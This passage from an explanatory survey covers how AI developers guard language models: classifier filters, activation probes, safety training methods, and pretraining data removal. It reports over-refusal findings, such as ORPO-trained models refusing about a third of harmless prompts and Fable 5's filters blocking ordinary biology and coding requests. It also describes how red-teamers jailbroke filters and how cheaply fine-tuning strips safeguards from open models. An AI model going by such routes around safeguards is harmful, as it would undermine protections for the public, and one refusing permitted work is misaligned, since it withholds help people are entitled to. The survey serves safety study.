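Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because participants had reworded many questions until they were no longer asking for anything dangerous. Safety training lowered the rate only from 16% to 14%, a small reduction compared with what the input classifier achieved alone.

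In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers for a week. Participants tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Anthropic points out that participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They had an automatic grader to check whether each answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged throughout, when it would normally have tried to fix any weakness it noticed.

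Even a filter that misses some harmful content could help if an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary weapon that takes 50 steps to build. With a helpful-only model, the attacker completes each step with probability 0.95. With the filter, the attacker gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, where the chance of success falls to 0.5. The average chance per step is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$. The filter therefore cuts the chance of completing all 50 steps from about 8% ($0.95^{50}$) to about 0.0002% ($0.77^{50}$). The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that a failed step can't be retried. Both assumptions make the filter look more effective than it would be. Still, the calculation explains why Anthropic worries much more about universal jailbreaks than about single leaked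 answers.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

In the first design, each classifier saw only half of the conversation, and attackers learned to make each half look harmless on its own.

Disguise of this kind also makes the generator less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack but only to 49% under the other. They warned that, given this difference, attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

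Their remedy, published in January 2026, was an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then scores the answer together with the prompt as each batch of tokens is generated. This needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well when given both sides of the conversation. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, which had used a smaller model to score the answers.

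To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 to the exchange classifier. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four, so the difference could be due to chance. Four of the attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, after 100 hours.

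The researchers then reduced the compute needed by using a cascade, in which one classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses $1/3 + 0.10$, or about 0.43 units on average, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that.

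The two stages differ in which mistakes do more harm. The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first one flags, so it can clear a harmless exchange flagged by mistake without the user noticing, but it can't catch a harmful one that the first stage missed. The team therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its collection.

With newer models and other savings, the cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate in both, and no participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's results therefore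 reflected the limits of its participants as well as the strength of the filter.

### Reading the generator's activations

Since the first stage accounted for most of the remaining cost, the obvious next step was to make it cheaper. An activation probe does this by scoring the generator's own activations, like the extra head that Redwood proposed. At each token $t$, the probe takes the activations from every layer of the generator, strings them together into one long list of numbers $a_t$, and computes a weighted sum:

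$$z_t = W^\top a_t + b.$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma(z_t)$ is again the estimated probability of harm. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that computing this estimate takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

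A plain probe of this kind is jumpy. One odd token can push the score up and stop a harmless answer. The researchers therefore trained it on the average of the latest $M$ scores,

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k},$$

with $M = 16$ working best. One spike then has little effect, while a harmful passage keeps the average high. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only a single number.

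The labels cause a different problem when two conversations begin with the same harmless text but only one goes on to give weapons instructions. Ordinary training penalises the probe for classifying the shared text as harmless in the conversation with the instructions and as harmful in the other, so the probe settles on a 50% probability of harm for that text.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by making some tokens count more than others:

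$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(h, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\kappa}}{\sum_{s=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_s/\kappa}}.$$

The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's harm score is highest. The constant $\kappa$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how sharply the weights concentrate there.

Suppose, for example, that the smoothed scores for three tokens are −3, −2 and 4, so the probe classifies the first two as harmless and the third as harmful. The third token gets 99.7% of the weight.

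| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

If the conversation is harmful, the low scores on its opening tokens were correct, and the new loss hardly penalises them. If the conversation is harmless, the one confidently wrong score dominates the loss, as it should, because a single alarm would have stopped the answer. The loss still penalises the probe for giving every token of a harmful conversation a low score. With three scores of −3, for example, the weights are equal and the loss is 3.05.

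The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It beat the cascade's smaller first-stage classifier and almost matched the larger one. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and together they did better than the running-maximum method from the first system. Using fewer layers made the probe worse.

That 1.4% warrants caution. The attacks were old, so nobody had designed them to beat this probe. The test also cut off anything beyond 20,000 tokens, and long inputs are a known difficulty for probes. And the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier did.

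A probe also lacks some of the independence from the generator that makes filters attractive. Its weights fit the activations of one generator, so a new generator needs a new probe, even if the developer trains both generators on the same data.

The researchers got the best results by using the probe and a separate classifier together. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which makes sense given that one reads activations and the other reads text. In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then makes its decision from a weighted average of the two scores:

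$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Anthropic argues that the probe adds security as well as saving money, because attackers can influence what a model writes more easily than they can manipulate its internal activations. The low overlap in errors is consistent with that argument, but it doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to fool it.

### The four systems compared

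Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design with newer models so that they could compare it with the three later systems:

| System | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
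| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, whereas the original system added almost 24% on an earlier model.

The gain in robustness is less certain. The final system's rate is based on a single vulnerability, and if attackers had found two, its rate would have been higher than the cascade's. But the three new designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance. The tests also differed in ways that statistics can't correct. Between testing the exchange classifier and the cascade, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the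 top prize to $35,000 and began giving participants sample questions with their grading checklists. The systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers thought this mattered little because most of the robustness comes from the classifier.

The final system refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the rebuilt 2025 design, but slightly more than the cascade. Anthropic describes a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, which overstates the improvement because the 0.38% came from a different version of the filter, with different rules and different traffic.

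Anthropic found that the filter refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 ending on 1 January 2026. That figure includes correct refusals, so false alarms can't have affected more than 0.05% of the traffic.

### Filters from other developers

OpenAI also filters in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe its system using documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent in 2025. A fast classifier determines only whether the text is about a dangerous subject, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the text it flags. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack instead. A subject is probably easier to recognise than a bad intention, but OpenAI's second stage then has to examine harmless text too, such as students' questions about cells.

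Developers without their own filter can download one, such as *Qwen3Guard*, which has a token-by-token version, or Llama Guard, a language model that checks both prompts and answers. They can also use the NeMo Guardrails toolkit to write their own rules for an application. Attackers can download these guards too and practise against them in private. Practising against Anthropic's filters leaves a record, and Anthropic keeps all traffic for its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

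### Filters on Claude Fable 5

The June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 tested whether the same approach could cover much broader subjects. Its hacking filters used a probe followed by a language model classifier, as in the January design. Anthropic trained them on examples of forbidden hacking, added attacks that its automated red-teamers invented, and gave extra weight to long tasks that the model does by itself. Other filters covered biology and chemistry, attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model, and the development of other frontier language models.

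When nobody tried to evade them, the hacking filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. They took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, which shows how much harmless-looking work a model can do before a task becomes recognizable as hacking.

The filters did less well against experts. Anthropic expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by the best red-teamers, but testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak for single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of a malicious task, though they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute warned against using these times to measure the filters' strength, because it had little time and had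 to adapt its methods to long tasks. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single questions and, according to Anthropic, got no harmful answers. Resistance to known attacks therefore appears to be weak evidence that a filter will resist new ones devised by a determined team.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around the filters that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June, within days of the launch, by imposing export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

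Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July. The retraining took less than three weeks, and supporters of filters say developers should be able to update them that quickly. However, the new classifier raised more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging, and the 99% figure applies only to one technique that the company already knew about.

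False alarms were already far more common than on earlier models. Fable 5's filters took effect in up to 5% of sessions at launch, while the January system had refused 0.05% of requests. The figures aren't directly comparable because a session can include many requests, but much of the difference comes from what each system was meant to block. The January system screened for weapons instructions, while Fable 5's filters had to catch most questions about biology and chemistry because Anthropic did not yet trust the filters to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted soon after the launch that examples of blocked requests were spreading online and that the filters "appear quite sensitive".

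Anthropic softened the effect by passing flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. It then narrowed the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the team rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or biology homework, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained little. Some legitimate research needs the same knowledge as building a weapon. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists have to grow the pathogen. Even a better classifier can't separate requests that look identical, so Anthropic plans to give vetted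 researchers special access for these cases.

Users can also probe a filter to find its limits if they can see when it takes effect. For this reason, Anthropic made some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible at launch, which let it target them more narrowly, with very few false alarms. After complaints, the company apologised and made them visible, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It warned that visible safeguards would have to be broader and would block more harmless requests until the classifiers improved.

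Developers face the same pressure whenever the generator becomes more capable. Anthropic widened the safety margin again for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic had also improved the classifiers, which raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to intervene than those on the less capable Claude Opus 5.

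## The view that safety belongs in the generator itself

Anyone who downloads a language model with a filter can delete the filter and keep the model. Xu and colleagues gave this in 2020 as one reason to put safety into the generator's own weights. They also said that a filter takes extra computation, because it is a second model to load and run, and that it makes an open-source release harder to share. Finally, they argued that in the longer term a dialogue agent should itself understand when what it is saying is unsafe, whereas a generator with a filter doesn't need to. They granted that a filter is easier to improve on its own.

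The compute argument has weakened, because a filter that reads the generator's activations can now add as little as 1% to the compute needed to run the generator. The argument about removal still holds, and developers have since added another that hardly applied to the chatbots of 2020. A well-trained generator can leave out the dangerous part of an answer and still help with the rest, whereas a filter can only block the answer. Generating another answer helps only if the generator was already fairly likely to produce a better one.

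### Learning from scores and comparisons

Developers do most safety training after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, and then reward it for good answers of its own. The main methods differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model makes the choices using written principles. With rule-based rewards, OpenAI splits a policy into clauses and scores each answer against them.

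Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a reward model. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. For safety training, the better answer is often a refusal and the worse one complies. If $p$ is the original generator and $q$ the one in training, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{q(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{q(y_l \mid x)}{p(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

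The loss falls when $q$ makes the better answer more likely, or the worse one less likely, than $p$ did. A variant called ORPO combines ordinary imitation of the better answer with a penalty that depends only on the odds of the two answers under $q$, so it needs no copy of the original generator.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared ORPO with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on plain answers and one on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe. They trained three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. These are the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B:

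| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and answers | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests, many of them disguised, and XSTest contains harmless ones that look harmful. All three models gave the fewest harmful answers to WildJailbreak when trained with ORPO, but each then refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Fine-tuning on reasoning nearly eliminated over-refusal in Gemma, but the other two models still refused 24% and 43% of the harmless prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues had to use a different training set for it, which may explain some of the difference in results.

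### Training the generator to reason about the policy

With human feedback or Constitutional AI, the generator is trained only on labels or scores derived from the policy, and it has to infer the rules from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach it the rules directly.

OpenAI starts with a model that can reason in writing before it answers but has had no safety training. It puts the relevant part of its safety policy before a request and has the model reason about the policy and then answer. A second model, which is also given the policy, discards the poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts of the remaining examples, keeps the reasoning that refers to it, and fine-tunes the model on them. The model therefore learns to recall and apply the policy without having it in the prompt. Finally, OpenAI trains the model by reinforcement learning,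 using a reward model that has access to the policy.

This comes closer than the older methods to the generator Xu and colleagues wanted, one that can recognise when its own answer would be unsafe. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model resisted more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o.

Later work on smaller models found that unsafe behaviour can survive safety training and reappear in some answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six open models on safety reasoning written by seven stronger ones. They then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. On many of the requests where a single sample had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers were also closer, as measured by KL divergence, to what the model would have written before the training.

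Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose, from the eight answers, the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. That cut successful attacks by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% on three tests, while scores fell by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. So a generator with policy training still gained a good deal from a selection step at the output, which counts against the hope that training will make such steps unnecessary. However, the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, and they learned from other models' reasoning. OpenAI's much larger models may retain less of their old behaviour.

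### Rewarding a safe answer that still helps

A generator trained to refuse bases its decision on the request, which can look innocent or sinister depending on its wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about setting off fireworks material but refused a blunter request for the same information.

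Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer. The supervised stage follows deliberative alignment, except that the generator learns to choose between answering in full, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with an explanation and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety $s$ from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness $h$ on the same scale. The reward is their product:

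$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A refusal that points the user to something useful can receive a high $h$, so training favors it over a bare apology.

The product behaves differently from the reward $u - \lambda t$, which subtracts a penalty for unsafe text. Suppose four possible answers to one request get the following invented scores. In the last column, $u = h$, $t = 1 - s$ and $\lambda = 0.3$.

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ | $u - 0.3\,t$ |
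|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Safe general guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Subtraction ranks the dangerous instructions above the safe guidance because the penalty is so small. Multiplication gives the dangerous instructions a reward of zero, however useful they are. But both methods favour the answer that slightly oversteps the policy. With subtraction, the developer could correct this by raising $\lambda$ above 1.5. Multiplication has no such setting, so the developer would have to make the safety scores harsher.

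To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts on illicit topics and rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Automatic grading gave similar results overall, although the new model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help.

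When models given safe-completion training fail, their failures tend to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to safe-completion training. In the controlled pair, that training made answers to these prompts more helpful and no less safe.

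### Giving a disguised request the same answer

A generator may refuse a plain request and then comply when the user wraps it in a story. Consistency training treats the refusal as the correct answer to both. In the simplest version, the developer takes a plain prompt $x$ and a disguised version $\tilde{x}$, draws an answer $y$ from the original generator's response to $x$, and trains the generator to give the same answer to $\tilde{x}$. The loss is

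$$-\log q(y \mid \tilde{x}), \qquad y \sim p(\cdot \mid x).$$

Nobody has to write the target answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that this keeps the training data from going stale. A fixed set of model answers can teach an old policy after the developer has changed it, or reduce a strong generator's abilities to those of the weaker one that produced the answers. The same method works on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. In that case, the disguised prompt is a question with the user's wrong opinion added.

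The simple version still trains on answers that the generator wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, found that this encourages the model to memorise the surface form of its examples. In their version, the generator answers the disguised prompt afresh at each step of training. A frozen copy then reads the plain prompt and evaluates each token $y_t$ of that answer:

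$$\delta_t = \log q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

A large positive $\delta_t$ means that the disguise has made the token much more likely than the plain request would have, and training pushes that probability back down. The sum of $\delta_t$ over an answer, averaged over many answers, is the KL divergence between the two response distributions.

Across three models, the new version lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the simple version lowered it to 11.2%. For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained an attacking model separately against each version of each generator. It broke 97% of the held-out cases when the generator had no consistency training and close to none after the new version. They report the simple version's defence as 87% in the abstract and about 95% in the results, so it is unclear how much worse it is than the new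 version. After jailbreak training with the simple version, one model's scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions fell to single digits, while the new version preserved much more of the model's ability.

Han and colleagues didn't compare their method with human feedback or DPO. Consistency training can only spread behaviour the generator already has, so if the generator's answer to the plain request is bad, the training will copy that bad answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that such training can make existing misalignment worse.

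### Changing the generator's internal representations

Besides the methods so far, which train on what the generator writes, there are others that act on its activations. Irpan and colleagues tried a form of consistency training that pulls the activations for the disguised prompt towards those for the plain one. They first tested the idea on a small model by copying the plain prompt's activations directly into the disguised prompt's run, which raised the model's rate of resisting a user's wrong opinion from 49% to 86%. Training on activations then worked about as well as training on outputs against sycophancy, but less well against jailbreaks.

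Circuit breaking trains the generator to keep its original activations on harmless text and to make its activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones. This disrupts whatever the generator would have computed on the harmful text. Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to the activations that bring out unwanted behaviour, then trains the generator to behave well despite them. RMU, an unlearning method, trains the generator so that its activations on unwanted text move towards a random direction.

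A developer can also steer the activations while the generator runs, without changing any weights. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this to turn bare refusals into ones that include an explanation and suggested alternatives.

### When anyone can download the generator

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can put a filter between the model and the user. Once it publishes the weights, it no longer controls the copies other people run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, note that open models may offer the dangerous capabilities of the leading closed ones a few months later. Open release is the strongest argument for building safety into the generator, because the developer can't enforce any safeguard outside the weights.

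But a user who has the weights can also defeat most of the methods above by training the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing techniques for making open models resist tampering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a likely reason. Safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability but leaves it intact, so further fine-tuning only has to remove the wrapper.

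This has led some researchers to address safety earlier, when the generator is trained. If the generator never learns how to make a weapon, someone who gets past the output filter can't recover that knowledge from it.

### Removing the material before pretraining

Using a classifier to screen the text a generator learns from is usually called data filtering. The term *data removal* avoids confusion with output filters, which screen the generator's answers.

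O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They listed terms common in research relevant to biological weapons and flagged any document containing at least two. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text. A milder filter passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept those it classified as harmless. Screening took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

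The resulting models did no better than chance on some questions about the removed subjects and showed no apparent loss of ability elsewhere. The questions covered facts related to biological weapons that are not dangerous in themselves, so the test measured knowledge of the field, which is only indirect evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Removing a whole document because a sentence or two is dangerous also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, this had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing whole documents. The model's scores on two medical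 exams fell to around chance, while its scores outside biology and medicine held up. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on larger models.

Removing data raises the worry that a generator with no experience of abuse would respond badly to it, which is why Xu and colleagues kept abusive messages in their training data. Rathi and Radford tested a version of this worry by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as a normal model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

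They suspect that the first model succeeded because it could distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. That would not help with insults, which combine ordinary words in hostile ways, and earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. Removing data therefore looks better suited to keeping specialist knowledge out of a model than to preventing abusive language, and Xu and colleagues' fear about such language may well have been justified.

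### How much retraining it takes to restore the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested how long their models' ignorance would last by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The models resisted learning the material for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They also remained ignorant of it after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, which quickly undid circuit breaking.

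Maiwald and colleagues calculated that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in rented computing time, and they put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100. They experimented on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as other models learn from text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but had almost no effect on predictions for others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost ability, and this cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. These prices apply to an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model, and some people may find those requirements harder to meet than the cost.

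Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the knowledge harder to restore by suppressing it during pretraining. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used part of it against the model. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model with nothing removed:

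| Model size (parameters) | Documents removed | Tokens removed | Documents removed, then RMU | Documents removed, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

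Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as document removal alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. RMU, applied after pretraining, added little. But retraining still took only 2.09 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the number used in pretraining. The figures are also far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* experiments, though the two aren't comparable because the studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether theirs could answer questions.

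All these safeguards make misuse harder without preventing it. Deleting a filter from an open model costs nothing, undoing refusal training costs very little, and restoring removed knowledge takes more computing and the right text. These obstacles may stop a casual user, but they are unlikely to stop an organisation with a modest budget and someone who knows how to train models.

### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

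O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without data on a subject still answered questions about it well when the prompt included a relevant passage. Models with circuit breaking did not, so data removal and circuit breaking complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

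They see a possible benefit for models that stay on the developer's servers. The developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights and let only trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. This would answer the objection that built-in safety treats every user alike, whereas a developer can switch off a filter for a vetted laboratory. Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which training confines the knowledge to a small set of parameters that the developer can keep for trusted users and remove from the public version.

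### How deep trained refusals go

Most deployed models have learned at least some dangerous material and rely on trained refusals to withhold it. Critics call this safety shallow. Irpan and colleagues summarise one account in which refusal training works mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, so a generator that gets past them without refusing is much more likely to continue. A filter that reads the whole answer doesn't have this weakness.

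Supporters can reply that this is a fault of particular training methods. Safe-completion training scores the whole answer, and deliberative alignment makes the generator reason before it answers. Nguyen and colleagues looked inside their models and found that the training method matters a good deal. In one model, plain fine-tuning had made refusal depend heavily on a single attention head, a small unit through which a model relates words to each other. Adding reasoning or preferences to the training reduced that dependence.

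They wanted three things from safety training. Refusal should not depend on a few fragile components, safety should not weaken the model's other abilities, and a developer should be able to correct mistakes with small, targeted edits. None of the training methods they tested achieved all three. ORPO resisted attacks best but refused too many harmless requests. Fine-tuning on reasoning made some corrections possible, but the model then had to write out its reasoning before each answer, which adds to the cost of running it.

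Correction proved difficult. Nguyen and colleagues tried to repair mistakes by adding a "refusal direction" $v$ to the activations $a$, so that $a' = a + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards refusing and a negative one towards complying. In Gemma with ORPO, pushing towards compliance reduced over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4% and let through only slightly more attacks. In Llama-3.1-8B with plain fine-tuning, a moderate push towards refusal cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 35.5% to 16.5%, and a push twice as strong cut it to zero. Changing a filter's threshold does not carry this risk because it does not alter the generator.

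These results come from small models and from methods that train on a fixed set of examples. Nguyen and colleagues left out methods in which the generator learns from scores on new answers it produces during training, because the changing data would have made the comparison harder to interpret. The comparison therefore omits the reinforcement learning used in safe-completions and in the final stage of deliberative alignment, and the version of consistency training that did best against jailbreaks. It is not yet known whether any of these would meet all three requirements.

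## The view that the generator should be trained for its filter

Ball and Haupt treat the generator and its filter as one system. Their method, Boundary Guidance, trains the generator to keep its answers away from the filter's threshold, so that the filter can confidently allow or block each one.

The general idea of training a model for the system it will be part of is older. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) found that the most accurate classifier didn't always give the best team results when people accepted its confident recommendations and checked its uncertain ones. *InfAlign* (2024) applied similar reasoning to best-of-$n$ sampling and found that a generator does better if its training takes the sampling step into account.

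### Drift towards the threshold

Suppose a question touches on a forbidden subject, and more detailed answers are both more useful and more dangerous. If training rewards usefulness and penalises rejected answers, the generator gets the highest reward by including as much detail as the filter allows. Its answers then cluster just under the threshold, where a small error in the score can let a harmful answer through or block a harmless one. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows that classifiers can give inconsistent scores to two sentences with the same meaning, so a change of wording may be enough to cause such an error.

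Whether this happens depends on the penalty. If it is pass/fail, an answer that scores 0.49 is penalised no more than one that scores 0.01, so training always favours the more useful answer. If the penalty grows with the score, a large enough $\lambda$ removes the incentive to drift. The drift also requires more useful answers to tend to be more dangerous. Ideal pass/fail training with no usefulness term would cause no drift, because it leaves the relative odds of accepted answers unchanged.

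Ball and Haupt argue for the drift but don't measure it, because none of their experiments trains a generator only to be filtered less. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. In it, a standard method for training under a safety limit repeatedly crossed the limit, while a method that kept a margin stayed within it but earned less reward. However, that limit applied to the model's average behaviour, whereas a filter judges single answers.

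### The value of an answer at each score

Ball and Haupt's decision model gives each score $t$ two values. $U_0(t)$ is the average value of showing an answer with that score, and $U_1(t)$ is the average value of rejecting it. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- $U_0$ never rises as the score rises.
- $U_1$ never falls as the score rises.
- The threshold $\tau$ is optimal, so that $U_0(\tau) = U_1(\tau)$.

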